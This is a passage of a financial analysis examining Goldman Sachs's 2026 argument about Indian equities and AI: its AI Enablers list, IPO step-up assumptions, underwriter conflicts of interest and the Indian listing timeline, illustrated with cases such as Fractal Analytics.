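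Many international funds divide their money between countries, so a fund manager who wanted more AI shares in 2025 could sell Indian banks and buy Taiwanese chipmakers. Figures in IANS's *Jefferies raises India allocation, cuts Korea and Taiwan* (2026) imply that Taiwan makes up about 27 per cent of a widely used Asian share index, South Korea 19 per cent and India 12 per cent. In IANS's *Indian equities set for strong FY27 on robust economic growth, earnings* (2026), Goldman's Sunil Koul put net foreign selling of Indian shares at close to $65 billion from peak to trough over two years. About $20 billion of that had returned by December.

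Goldman has also given reasons other than AI for the selling. In November 2025, it blamed India's worst underperformance in two decades on high starting valuations and expectations of slower growth, according to Rediff's *GS Upgrades India to Overweight, Sees Market Rise*. The following spring, it blamed expensive oil. *Trent, Paytm, 10 other alpha stocks ideas by Goldman Sachs* (Mudgill, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the bank mentioned investors' worries about AI, but only after oil, earnings and valuations.

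### Why AI hurts Indian IT companies

AI counts against India's big IT companies because they earn most of their income by writing, testing and maintaining software for foreign clients, often charging for the hours their engineers work.

Suppose a client pays $30 an hour for each of 100 engineers, who work 2,000 hours a year. The bill is $6 million. If the engineers cost their employer $20 an hour, it keeps $2 million. If AI tools let 70 engineers do the same work, the bill falls to $4.2 million and the employer keeps $1.4 million. Both fall by 30 per cent, even though each engineer gets more done.

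A fixed price would protect the supplier for a while, because it would still collect $6 million as its costs fell to $2.8 million. But the client would probably ask for a lower price at renewal. In July, according to Business Standard, the credit rating agency Crisil said that clients were renegotiating deals, prices were under strain and work was slowing as companies reconsidered their technology spending.

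Cheaper software could also lead clients to order more of it. In the example, the supplier would need about 43 per cent more work to recover its old revenue. Goldman doesn't seem to expect a quick recovery. In November it still advised clients to hold a smaller proportion of Indian IT shares than the index (Wadhwa, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Upgrades India to Overweight, Nifty Target 28,500 by 2027-End*).

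IT companies can explain only a small part of the Nifty's weakness, though. At their August weight, a one-third fall in their share prices would lower the index by less than 3 per cent. The "anti-AI" label probably came more from the lack of companies that gain from AI than from the companies that lose from it.

### Goldman's answer: 42 AI Enablers

In September Goldman replied that investors were looking in the wrong place. Its India AI Enablers, 42 listed companies that supply power, data centres and semiconductors, had risen 60 per cent so far in 2026, while the Nifty 50 had fallen 12 per cent. Most are small or mid-sized, so a fund that tracks a big index owns little of them. But Business Standard's list of members also includes large companies such as Bharti Airtel (telecoms) and Larsen & Toubro (engineering), which do most of their business outside AI.

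Goldman continued to argue against the idea that buying Indian stocks amounts to betting against AI, as Business Today reported on 1 October in *Goldman Sachs pushes back on 'short AI' India narrative, says report* (2026).

The bank also argued that the rally was not a bubble. Since 2025, it said, the Enablers had returned 53 per cent, of which earnings growth contributed 65 percentage points and falling valuations took away 12. Such a split starts from a simple identity:

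**Share price = earnings per share × price-earnings ratio**

The price-earnings ratio is the price investors pay for each dollar of a company's annual earnings. A company that earns $10 a share and has a ratio of 20 has a share price of $200. If its earnings grow by 65 per cent, to $16.50, and the ratio stays at 20, the share price also rises by 65 per cent, to $330. If the ratio slips to about 18.5 instead, the price rises by only 53 per cent, to $306. The $24 difference is 12 per cent of the original price.

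Changing the order of the steps gives a different answer. If the ratio first falls by 12 per cent, the price drops from $200 to $176, and earnings then have to grow by 74 per cent to lift it to $306. Goldman's numbers fit both methods, so the Enablers' earnings may have grown by 65 to 74 per cent while their valuations fell by 7 to 12 per cent. Either way, investors were paying less for each dollar of earnings than before, which is good evidence against a purely speculative rally. The evidence is weaker if "earnings" means analysts' forecasts for the coming year, which strategists often use in such calculations, because forecasts can be too optimistic.

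If "since 2025" means since the start of that year, and Goldman calculated both returns in the same way, a 53 per cent gain overall and a 60 per cent gain in 2026 imply that the Enablers lost about 4 per cent in 2025. All of the gain would then have come in less than nine months. That is hard to reconcile with Koul's remark to IANS in December that India's AI beneficiaries had been doing very well while the wider market struggled "over the last one or two years".

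### What hindsight could do to the numbers

Goldman published the list in September 2026, after the shares had risen. According to Business Standard, the companies on it have visible orders or projects, capital commitments and partnerships in the AI supply chain. Those criteria are sensible, but they favour companies that have already done well.

Suppose an analyst listed 100 possible AI suppliers at the start of 2025. By September 2026, half of them have won large AI orders and their shares are up 80 per cent. The other half have won none and their shares are down 20 per cent, so the full list has returned 30 per cent on average. A second analyst, starting in September 2026, picks 42 companies with large AI orders and reports a return of 80 per cent. Neither analyst has cheated, but no investor could have bought the second list in 2025, because nobody knew then which companies would win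 the orders.

The split between earnings and valuations doesn't solve this problem. Companies that have won orders are also the ones whose profits have grown, so hindsight may inflate the 65 points from earnings at least as much as it inflates the share prices.

Some evidence suggests that the rally extended beyond a few lucky picks. All three of Goldman's layers (power, data centres and semiconductors) rose 40 to 80 per cent in 2026, and all nine of its smaller categories beat the MSCI India index. But only six of the nine gained more than 20 per cent, and in a falling market a category could beat the index without rising at all. Infinity Compliance's *Small Indian companies are making big mark in AI* reports that 28 smaller Indian companies linked to AI infrastructure had added $47 billion in market value, a count it attributes to Bloomberg. That is almost as much as the lower end of Goldman's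 October forecast, and it came from companies that had already listed. But Bloomberg was also describing some of the year's biggest winners, so its count has the same weakness as Goldman's figures. A fairer test would follow the same 42 companies from September 2026 onwards.

### From listed companies to private ones

The September list countered the claim that India has no AI shares, but it made India look like a market of suppliers, with almost no companies building models or selling AI products. Goldman responded with the October note and Moe's argument that new listings would add variety.

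The forecast only partly supports this argument, because about two-thirds of the expected value would come from upstream companies, which do much the same things as the Enablers. The other third would come from the model builders and AI product companies that the market lacks.

In November Goldman recommended India for nearly the opposite reason. Moe's team described the country as an attractive way to diversify for investors with a lot of money in AI, according to Wadhwa. Koul told IANS that the bank had upgraded India "as a balancing factor for our AI views". Goldman expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027, which would hurt Taiwan and South Korea most. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, had already raised his recommended holding of Indian shares for similar reasons, IANS reported.

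Goldman's two views are consistent. India's large indices contain little AI today, but a group of smaller companies, listed and private, could still do well from it. Even $100 billion of new AI shares would be less than 3 per cent of the $3.5 trillion that the Indian market was worth in 2021, so the listings would hardly make India's market as dependent on AI as Taiwan's. But the two views appeal to different investors. An investor who wants protection from an AI slump has reason to be wary of the companies in the October forecast, because a slump would make it harder for them to list at four times their present value.

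### Goldman's changing view of India

Goldman rates each Asian market by how much of it clients should own. "Overweight" means more than its share of the benchmark index, and "marketweight" means about the same. The bank raised India to overweight in November 2025, then cut it back to marketweight on 26 March 2026. India imports most of its oil, and war between the United States and Iran had driven the price above $110 a barrel. Thapliyal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs downgrades Indian equities to 'marketweight' from 'overweight'*, reported the cut and the lower earnings forecasts behind it, and Business Today's *Why Goldman Sachs cut its Nifty target* (2026) gave the new target for the Nifty. Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Upgrades India To 'Overweight', Raises Nifty 50 Target To 28,500* reported the return to overweight on 17 November.

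| | Before the March cut | 26 March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Overweight | Marketweight | Overweight |
| 12-month Nifty 50 target | 29,300 | 25,900 | 28,500 |
| Forecast earnings growth, 2026 | 16% | 8% | 11% |
| Forecast earnings growth, 2027 | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Goldman based its November upgrade mainly on profits rather than AI. It examined results from 155 companies making up about 96 per cent of the MSCI India index by value. Excluding commodity producers, their profits had grown 16 per cent in a year, the fastest growth in two years. Nearly half had beaten expectations, and fewer than a third had missed them. The new forecasts reversed a little more than half of the bank's March cuts. The upgrade came after much of the recovery, when the market had already risen more than 10 per cent in two weeks, according to Business Today's *Nifty at 28,500 by 2027?* (2026).

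Goldman was therefore still neutral on India as a whole when it published the AI forecast on 19 October. Its view for the second half of 2026 had favoured banks and large companies over expensive mid-sized ones, as Outlook Business reported, and many of the AI Enablers are mid-sized. A bank that wanted only to talk up Indian shares would hardly have spent most of the year at marketweight. The October note was also not part of a general enthusiasm for India that the bank had held all along.

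### What Goldman earns from Indian listings

A company that goes public hires investment banks, called underwriters or lead managers, to prepare the offer, find buyers and help set the price. These banks usually receive a percentage of the money raised, so they earn more in fees when there are more and larger listings.

Goldman has already helped take an Indian AI company public. Fractal Analytics' *Abridged Prospectus* (2026) lists it as one of four lead managers of the company's February IPO, alongside Kotak Mahindra Capital, Morgan Stanley and Axis Capital. The law firm White & Case, which advised on the deal, put its size at $314 million and called Fractal the first Indian company devoted purely to AI to list.

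The same prospectus lists recent IPOs handled by each of the four banks. Goldman's include Amagi Media Labs, which makes software for television companies, the online education company PhysicsWallah and the home services app Urban Company, as well as a cement maker and two financial companies. So technology is a large part of its Indian IPO business.

Goldman's share-sale business in India is growing. domain-b's *Goldman Sachs doubles down on India, climbs Wall Street rankings* reports that the bank helped sell more than $4 billion of Indian shares in 23 deals in 2025 and entered the top five in a ranking of investment banks in the country. More than 100 Indian companies raised a record $22 billion in IPOs that year.

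Goldman could earn underwriting fees if its October forecast comes true, but they would be small for a bank with revenue of more than $50 billion a year. Suppose the companies list at a combined $50 billion to $100 billion and sell 15 per cent of their shares, raising $7.5 billion to $15 billion. If underwriters charge 2 per cent, they will earn $150 million to $300 million between them. If Goldman gets a tenth of that, it will make $15 million to $30 million, spread over two to five years. These percentages are invented, but the fees would still be small for Goldman if they were much higher.

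Goldman's financial interest is somewhat larger than its fees alone. According to domain-b, Goldman uses share sales to win lending and merger advisory work, which can continue for years after an IPO. The money also matters much more to the bankers who work on Indian deals than to the bank as a whole. Goldman can also profit from investor interest in Indian AI without underwriting anything, since clients who act on its research may trade through it.

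### Do underwriters' analysts exaggerate?

Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly with American data. In the best-known study, *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack examined 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations from the banks that had managed each IPO with those from other brokers.

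In the month after the banks were allowed to publish research on the new shares, analysts at the lead underwriters issued about 50 per cent more buy recommendations than other analysts did. Over the following year, the shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended did about 5 per cent worse than those of companies of similar size, while the shares that other analysts recommended did about 13 per cent better. If the underwriters' analysts were more positive because they knew the companies better, the shares they recommended should have done better than the others.

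The result doesn't prove that analysts wrote things they didn't believe. A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and that bank's analyst may be sincerely wrong, though an investor who follows the advice loses just as much either way.

A later study is closer to what Goldman did in October because it looks at forecasts of growth over several years. In *The Relation between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price Performance Following Equity Offerings* (2000), Patricia Dechow, Amy Hutton and Richard Sloan found that analysts were generally too optimistic when companies sold new shares. Analysts who worked for the lead underwriter were the most optimistic, and their forecasts were higher when the company paid their employer larger fees.

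In 2003 ten American banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle regulators' charges that investment banking had influenced their research. Goldman, one of the ten, paid $110 million without admitting or denying the charges. The settlement and new industry rules barred bankers from deciding analysts' pay and analysts from attending the meetings where banks compete for deals. India's market regulator, SEBI, has had similar rules for research analysts since 2014.

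The rules seem to have worked, though not completely. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Ohad Kadan and colleagues compared recommendations from before and after the changes. Afterwards, analysts whose banks had recently underwritten a company's shares were no more likely than others to issue a positive recommendation on it, but they were still less willing to issue a negative one.

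These findings apply only loosely to the October note. Moe is a strategist who writes about whole markets, and some of the private companies in his forecast may never hire Goldman. He has less incentive to exaggerate than an analyst who can win or keep a deal by praising one client, because a forecast for a whole industry helps every bank that might underwrite its listings. But his forecast is also harder to check, since nobody can compare it with a single company's share price a year later.

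### Does disclosure solve the problem?

Goldman discloses on the front page of a March report, for example, that it "does and seeks to do business with companies covered in its research reports" and may have a conflict of interest (Goldman Sachs, 2026). This kind of notice is honest, but it appears whether or not the companies covered will ever pay Goldman, so readers can't use it to judge how large the conflict is in a particular case.

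Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. Volunteers who were told of the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough. The experiment doesn't measure Goldman's bias, since a research department has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is a reason for caution about disclosure.

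The disclosure of the assumptions is more useful, because a reader who suspects optimism can substitute lower numbers. Bias could most easily enter through the fourfold step-up, which is a single judgement about several years of growth. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan found that underwriters' analysts were most optimistic in this kind of forecast.

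## Is a fourfold rise in value plausible?

AI companies that have already gone public mostly suggest a step-up well below 4. Fractal Analytics, which Goldman helped to list in February 2026, went public at about 0.7 times its last private valuation. Two Chinese model builders that listed in Hong Kong a month earlier had step-ups of 1.9 and 1.5 at their offer prices, although both shares then rose steeply. A single fast-growing company could well quadruple in value before its IPO, but Goldman's forecast requires an average fourfold rise across 18 to 35 Indian companies.

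### Fractal listed below its private valuation

Fractal, a Mumbai company founded in 2000, sells AI and data analysis to large businesses in consumer goods, banking, healthcare and technology. Moneycontrol Hindi, in a November 2026 report on Fractal's results, calls it India's first listed AI company. That depends on what counts as an AI company, since the data analytics company Latent View went public in 2021.

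Fractal's private valuation passed $1 billion in January 2022, when the investment firm TPG put in $360 million, according to The Mainstream's *Fractal Analytics IPO debut reflects cautious sentiment around AI stocks in India* (2026). In July 2025 existing shareholders sold about $170 million of their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.4 billion. Seven months later the IPO price of ₹900 a share valued it at ₹15,480 crore ($1.71 billion), according to Reuters reports collected on Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics* page. The step-up was therefore:

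**$1.71 billion ÷ $2.4 billion = 0.71**

Fractal listed below its last private valuation, and a weaker rupee explains only a small part of the drop. The private valuation of $2.4 billion was roughly ₹20,600 crore at the July 2025 exchange rate of about ₹86 to the dollar, so the IPO value was a quarter lower in rupees too.

The step-up of 0.71 slightly overstates how well earlier investors did, because it includes money raised in the IPO. According to HDFC Sky (2026), the IPO included ₹1,030 crore (about $114 million) of new shares and ₹1,810 crore of shares sold by existing holders. Without the new money, the step-up was 0.66, so an investor who bought in July 2025 had lost about a third of the purchase price in dollars by the time of the IPO.

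Demand was modest. Buyers applied for 2.81 times the shares on offer, but Reuters reported that the IPO was fully subscribed only on the last day and that small investors didn't take up all the shares reserved for them. The law firm White & Case, which advised the banks on the deal, nevertheless said the offering attracted "strong interest from retail investors". The shares opened at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange and closed their first day at ₹847.15, nearly 6 per cent below the IPO price, according to Trendlyne's *Fractal Analytics Ltd*.

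| | Share price | Market capitalisation | Multiple of the July 2025 valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, February 2026 | ₹900 | $1.71 billion | 0.71 |
| First-day close, 16 February | ₹847.15 | $1.61 billion | 0.67 |
| After annual results, May | ₹1,097.55 | $1.98 billion | 0.82 |
| 11 August | ₹824.05 | $1.5 billion | 0.62 |
| 1 December | ₹819.95 | $1.5 billion | 0.62 |

The August price comes from Share.Market and the December price from Value Research's *Fractal Analytics Ltd*, which lists the highest price as ₹1,119.60. Even at that price, Fractal was worth about $2 billion, so its market capitalisation has never reached the July 2025 valuation. Fractal would have had to list at $9.6 billion, or more than ₹5,000 a share, to match Goldman's assumed average.

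### Strong results, but a low price

Fractal Analytics's November results showed revenue for the quarter to September up 20 per cent from a year earlier to ₹956.5 crore, passing $100 million for the first time, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026). Net profit rose 139 per cent, from ₹33.2 crore to ₹79.2 crore. The shares gained about 13 per cent on the morning of the results, but on 1 December they were still 9 per cent below the IPO price.

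At constant exchange rates, Fractal's revenue grew only 10 per cent. About half the reported increase came from the weaker rupee, which makes foreign income worth more in India but doesn't count toward Goldman's forecast, because that is in dollars. The profit increase is also measured against a poor quarter the year before. Fractal had earned ₹103 crore in the December quarter and ₹117 crore in the March quarter, both well above the ₹79.2 crore it reported in November.

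Analysts expect growth to continue, though not fast enough for a fourfold rise in five years. According to Zerodha's page, Goldman began covering the shares in March with a "neutral" rating and forecast revenue growth of 20 per cent a year until the financial year 2030. At that rate, revenue would take between seven and eight years to quadruple. The neutral rating is also some evidence that Goldman doesn't automatically praise companies it has helped to list. The brokerage PL Capital expected profit to grow much faster than revenue, by 44.5 per cent a year over two years. That would double profit, but quadrupling it would take almost two more years at the same pace.

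Kotak, whose investment banking arm managed the IPO, set a price target of ₹1,000 a share in August, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026). That price would raise Fractal's value to about three-quarters of its July 2025 valuation.

Fractal's price is low partly because it resembles the IT companies investors have been selling. Its own AI products bring in only 4 per cent of revenue, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026), and most of the rest comes from services. Product revenue grew 39 per cent in a year. If it grew at that rate for five years while other revenue grew 10 per cent a year, total revenue would reach only about 1.75 times its current level. Chief executive Srikanth Velamakanni also expects growth from acquisitions and from contracts worth more than $10 million, which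 Fractal has rarely won.

Fractal is therefore a reasonable test for the software and services companies in Goldman's downstream group. It is a weaker test for data centres and power suppliers, which account for most of the forecast and don't earn their income by charging for engineers' time.

### Other Indian listings

Amagi Media Labs, the television software company that Goldman also helped take public, similarly fell in value. It was valued at $1.4 billion in a 2022 investment and about $860 million at its January 2026 IPO, or about 0.6 times the earlier figure.

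Jio Platforms did better, but over a much longer period. Google's investment in July 2020 valued Jio at ₹4.36 lakh crore, then about $58 billion. Jio's shares rose 27 per cent on their first day in October 2026, taking its market capitalisation to just over ₹13 lakh crore, which implies a value of about ₹10.3 lakh crore (roughly $107 billion) at the IPO price. After more than six years, Jio's value at the IPO price was 2.4 times its 2020 valuation in rupees, but only 1.8 times in dollars.

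Zetwerk, which makes electronics for other companies, is a useful hardware comparison. Investors valued it at about $3.1 billion in late 2024. According to Reuters, in March 2026 it was preparing an IPO at about $4 billion, with Goldman among the banks. That would be 1.3 times the 2024 valuation, or 1.2 times without the $300 million of new shares it planned to sell.

In dollars, Jio's value grew about 10 per cent a year, and Zetwerk's would have grown about 14 per cent a year if it listed at its target valuation at the end of 2026. Fractal was valued at just over $1 billion in January 2022, and its value grew no more than 14 per cent a year from then to its IPO. At 14 per cent a year, a company's value takes more than ten years to quadruple.

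Investors have been far more enthusiastic about data centre companies. Shares in ESDS Software Solution, which runs data centres, rose more than 300 per cent within three weeks of the company's listing on 4 September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Data centre bet makes ESDS one of India's best-performing new listings* (2026). Even if ESDS had listed at only its private valuation, that rise would have taken its value past Goldman's fourfold multiple. But the rise came after the IPO, and Goldman's assumption, as IANS reported it, concerns the value at which companies list.

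Another data centre company, Sify Infinit Spaces, sought a valuation of up to $4.2 billion in an IPO planned for March 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sify Infinit to seek $4.2 billion valuation in India IPO* (2026). That is well above the $2.9 billion that the average company in Goldman's forecast would be worth at listing. An asking price is weak evidence of what investors will pay, but it suggests that listings of the size Goldman assumes are realistic in this industry.

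Small AI companies can also disappoint. GenXAI Analytics, which sells software and services for managing business performance, opened 20 per cent below its IPO price of ₹116 on the SME board in June, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Genxai Analytics IPO Listing* (2026). Demand for the IPO had been strong, and the shares rose to the exchange's daily limit after opening. The drop shows how much a step-up can depend on whether it is measured at the IPO price or the opening price. A company that set its IPO price at four times its private valuation and then opened 20 per cent lower would have a step-up of 3.2 at the opening price. GenXAI's own step-up can't be calculated from these prices, because that requires an earlier private valuation.

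### The Chinese model builders

The best precedent for very high prices is in Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers of large AI models, listed on 8 and 9 January 2026. Private investors had valued Zhipu at about $3.4 billion and MiniMax at about $4.2 billion in 2025. They were worth about $6.6 billion and $6.5 billion at their IPO prices.

Zhipu's shares rose 13 per cent on their first day of trading, while MiniMax's more than doubled, raising its step-up from 1.5 to 3.2. By 20 February each company was worth about HK$300 billion ($38 billion), roughly 11 times Zhipu's private valuation and nine times MiniMax's.

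Both companies were making large losses, so profits can't explain those increases. Their revenue was growing quickly but was still tiny. At their IPO prices, MiniMax was worth more than 200 times its 2024 revenue and Zhipu about 150 times.

Scarcity probably explains some of the rise. Investors who wanted to own shares in a Chinese developer of large language models had very few listed companies to choose from, and each IPO offered less than a tenth of the company. More than half of those shares went to cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy shares and hold them for a fixed period, so few were left for everyone else.

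A company's market capitalisation can rise sharply when few of its shares are available to buy. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and sells 10 million of them at $10 each, while the other holders are not yet allowed to sell. The shares available are worth $100 million. If investors want to hold $200 million worth, the price has to rise to about $20. The market capitalisation then doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, although the company's business hasn't changed.

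### Could scarcity do the same in India?

India has few AI shares, and the enthusiasm for ESDS suggests that investors will sometimes pay a great deal for them. But Fractal listed at a discount in February, even though it was then about as close to a pure AI investment as the Indian market offered. Scarcity seems to raise prices only when investors already want that kind of business.

The companies most like Zhipu and MiniMax are also a very small part of Goldman's forecast. The seven midstream companies are worth about $2 billion together. If companies making up half of that value listed at nine times their present valuation instead of four, they would add $9 billion to the market instead of $4 billion. The extra $5 billion wouldn't make up for weak listings in the other two groups.

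Indian AI stocks would also become less scarce as the forecast came true. The first Indian data centre company to list might get a very high price because investors have few alternatives, but later ones would have to compete with those already listed. Goldman's upper estimate requires about half of the 70 companies to list, so it is hard to rely on a premium that exists because so few are listed now.

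### What is a normal step-up?

None of the six completed listings in the table below reached a multiple of 2 at its IPO price. The table also includes CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips and would be upstream in Goldman's classification.

| Company | Last private valuation used | Value at IPO price | Step-up | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $3.4 billion | $6.6 billion | 1.9 | Less than a year |
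| Jio Platforms | $58 billion | $107 billion | 1.8 | 6 years |
| MiniMax | $4.2 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 | Less than a year |
| CoreWeave | $23 billion | $23 billion | 1.0 | 4 months |
| Fractal | $2.4 billion | $1.71 billion | 0.7 | 7 months |
| Amagi | $1.4 billion | $0.86 billion | 0.6 | 3 years |

The average step-up is about 1.25. If Goldman used that figure and kept its other assumptions, its forecast would fall to between $16 billion and $31 billion. However, six well-known companies are not a representative sample. The table is also somewhat unfair to Goldman, because four of the six had their last private valuation within a year of listing, while Goldman's companies have two to five years to grow.

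CoreWeave's step-up depends heavily on the starting date. Investors valued the company at about $7 billion in December 2023, 15 months before its IPO. Measured from then, its step-up was 3.3 instead of 1.0. Its revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024, so growth in the business supported most of the increase in value.

A typical Indian data centre or power company is unlikely to increase its revenue eightfold in a year, as CoreWeave did. CoreWeave was one of the fastest-growing companies of the AI boom, and it borrowed billions of dollars to buy chips. If many of Goldman's upstream companies grew that fast, the group could easily average a fourfold rise in value.

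A few such successes could still lift the average. Suppose ten companies of equal value go public. If two list at ten times their present value and the other eight at 1.5 times, the average step-up is 3.2. If three list at ten times and the other seven at 1.5 times, it is slightly above 4. Goldman's assumption could therefore hold even if most of the companies had disappointing results, provided nearly a third did extremely well.

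### Private valuations can be too high to begin with

A step-up also depends on whether the private valuation was right. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), the economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined the legal terms on which 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion) had raised money. The reported valuations were on average 48 per cent higher than the companies' fair value. At fair value, 65 of the 135 fell below the $1 billion threshold.

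The error comes from treating all shares as equally valuable. Investors in late funding rounds usually get preferred shares. If the company is sold cheaply, these shares entitle them to their money back before other shareholders get anything. Founders and employees have ordinary shares without that protection. The usual calculation multiplies the price of the newest preferred shares by the total number of shares, including ordinary ones that are worth less.

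Tamarind, the invented company, had 8 million shares and a private valuation of $100 million, based on a price of $12.50 a share. Suppose the fund owns 2 million preferred shares, bought for $25 million, and a buyer will soon acquire Tamarind for either $120 million or $20 million, with equal probability.

At $120 million, every share is worth $15. At $20 million, the fund takes everything, or $10 for each of its shares, and the other shareholders get nothing. A preferred share is therefore worth $12.50 on average, which is what the fund paid, but an ordinary share is worth $7.50. The fund's 2 million shares are worth $25 million and the other 6 million are worth $45 million. Tamarind's fair value is $70 million, so the headline figure of $100 million is 43 per cent too high.

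In India, preferred shares have to convert into ordinary shares before an IPO. If Tamarind went public instead of being sold, the stock market would value it at about $70 million, a step-up of 0.7, even though its prospects had not changed.

Some investors negotiate protection against a poor IPO as well. In 2014 the American payments company Square sold preferred shares for $15.46 each and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. A year later it went public at $9 and had to give those buyers extra shares worth about $93 million. Its headline valuation of $6 billion had been calculated as if every share carried the same guarantee.

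If Goldman's starting values were inflated by 48 per cent, the eligible companies would be worth about $34 billion instead of $50 billion. For them to list at four times the headline figure, their fair value would have to grow 5.9-fold over five years, or 43 per cent a year instead of 32 per cent.

The correction is probably smaller for Goldman's list. Gornall and Strebulaev studied American companies worth more than $1 billion, and many of the Indian companies are smaller. Indian companies that belong to industrial groups may never have sold preferred shares to a venture capital fund. IANS also refers to the companies' "estimated" worth, so Goldman may have made its own adjustments.

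It is also unclear how much of Fractal's decline the problem explains. Buyers in the July 2025 deal bought existing shares, which often carry fewer special rights than newly issued preferred shares. Sentiment towards software companies also worsened before the IPO.

### Growth in profits or a higher price

A company's value can quadruple because its earnings quadruple, because investors pay four times as much for the same earnings, or through a combination of the two. The table starts with a company with a price-earnings ratio of 40, close to Fractal's 38 in December, and shows the ratio it would need five years later to be worth four times as much.

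| Profit growth per year | Profit after five years | Price-earnings ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 99 |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 64 |
| 32% | 4.0 times | 40 |
| 45% | 6.4 times | 25 |

The last row may be the most realistic route for a successful company, because price-earnings ratios usually fall as growth slows. It requires profits to rise more than sixfold.

Fractal fits that pattern, except that its profits did not grow nearly enough. The July 2025 valuation was about 93 times its profit of ₹223 crore for the year to March 2025. By December 2026 its profit over the latest four quarters had risen to ₹376 crore, according to Value Research, an increase of 69 per cent. But the price-earnings ratio had fallen by 59 per cent, to 38, so the company's value in rupees fell by 31 per cent. Much of the ratio's fall came after early June, when it was still 58, according to Stock Analysis'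 *Fractal Analytics Statistics*.

Shares in the server maker Netweb Technologies, one of Goldman's listed AI Enablers, rose sixfold, from ₹500 when it went public in July 2023 to above ₹3,000 by late 2025. Its annual profit rose 2.4 times, from ₹47 crore to ₹114 crore, and investors paid 2.5 times as much for each rupee of profit. Profit growth alone would have more than doubled the share price but left it well short of quadrupling.

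Nearly all of ESDS's rise must have come from investors paying more relative to its profits, because a data centre company can't quadruple its profits in three weeks. The IPO price may have been too low. Zhipu's and MiniMax's early gains also came mainly from investors' expectations. CoreWeave's value, by contrast, rose before its IPO largely because the business grew.

Expectations are especially hard to meet for companies that are already expensive. Sarvam is already valued at more than 300 times its revenue, and a fourfold rise would make it worth $6 billion. If investors then paid 20 times revenue, Sarvam would need annual revenue of $300 million to justify that value, about 64 times its 2026 revenue. At Fractal's current price of about four times revenue, it would need $1.5 billion.

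A large rise in value may be easier to justify for data centre and power companies, because investors can value them on contracts, equipment and existing profits. If their profits are growing as strongly as those of the listed suppliers that Sunil Koul described to IANS, that growth could account for most of the rise, and new money from shareholders could account for some of the rest.

### What happens after the IPO

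A high value at listing may not last. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), Jay Ritter studied 1,526 American companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. In the three years after their first day of trading, their shares returned 34 per cent on average, while those of similar established companies returned 62 per cent. An investor in the new companies ended up with 83 cents for every dollar they would have had from investing in the established ones.

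In Ritter's updated data, newly listed American companies have generally done worse than the market in the three years after listing, although the gap narrows when he compares them with companies of similar size and type. New listings with little revenue at their IPO have done especially badly, which is a reason for caution about AI companies that list before they have many customers.

The American design software company Figma is an extreme recent case. A 2024 sale of employees' shares valued it at $12.5 billion, and its July 2025 IPO, at $33 a share, valued it at $19.3 billion, about 1.5 times as much. The shares closed their first day at $115.50, which put Figma's value at more than 5 times the 2024 figure. By December they were trading under $40, down about two-thirds from their first-day close.

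Goldman's formula stops at listing and doesn't allow for a fall of that kind. If Indian AI companies list over several years, the first will have traded for up to three years by the end of the forecast period. The value AI listings have added to the market by 2031 will therefore depend on both their listing prices and how the shares perform afterwards.

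## How many of these companies could list in India within five years?

Goldman's lower assumption of about 18 listings in five years is close to the current pace, since at least four Indian AI companies listed in 2026. The upper assumption of 35 would require almost twice that pace. Reaching either number within two years looks very unlikely, because a company that starts preparing now would need most of that time to get ready.

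### From hiring bankers to the first trade

A mainboard IPO begins when a company appoints investment banks. The banks work with lawyers and auditors to prepare three years of accounts in the form SEBI requires and write a draft prospectus covering the business, its owners, its debts and its risks. The company then files the draft with SEBI and the stock exchanges.

SEBI's staff check whether the draft tells investors enough, not whether the shares are a good investment. They send the company questions, then issue "observations", a list of points it must deal with before it can go ahead. The press usually calls this SEBI approval. The company normally has 12 months to open its IPO, and if it waits longer it has to file again.

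When the market looks favourable, the company publishes an updated prospectus with a price range. Tamarind, the invented company, might offer its shares at $38 to $40. Bidding then stays open for at least three working days. Investors say how many shares they want and at what price, and the company and its banks use the bids to set the final price, a process called book-building. Trading starts three working days after bidding closes.

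Legal Suvidha, an Indian compliance firm, estimates that listing takes nine to fifteen months from the time a company appoints bankers. The later stages can take only a few months. Jio Platforms filed in June 2026, according to Redseer, and held its IPO in October. The electronics manufacturer Zetwerk also listed in October, about three months after the regulatory clearance reported in Free Press Journal's *Sebi Clears IPO Plans Of Zetwerk, Marri Retail, Tonbo Imaging*.

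Preparing to list takes longer than the paperwork. Redseer says a company needs at least 18 to 24 months to get ready after deciding to list, and that most start six months too late. If the paperwork begins only once the company is ready, the whole process takes 27 to 39 months. A company hoping to list by October 2028, two years after Goldman's note, would have had to start between July 2025 and July 2026. One hoping to list by October 2031 could start as late as July 2029. The stages overlap in practice, so companies could start a little later than these dates, but most of the listings would still have to come late in Goldman's five-year period.

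### A profit record or institutional buyers

A company can qualify for a mainboard IPO in two ways. Under SEBI's *Eligibility requirements for an initial public offer* (2018), the profit route requires all of the following:

- an operating profit in each of the past three years, averaging at least ₹15 crore (about $1.6 million);
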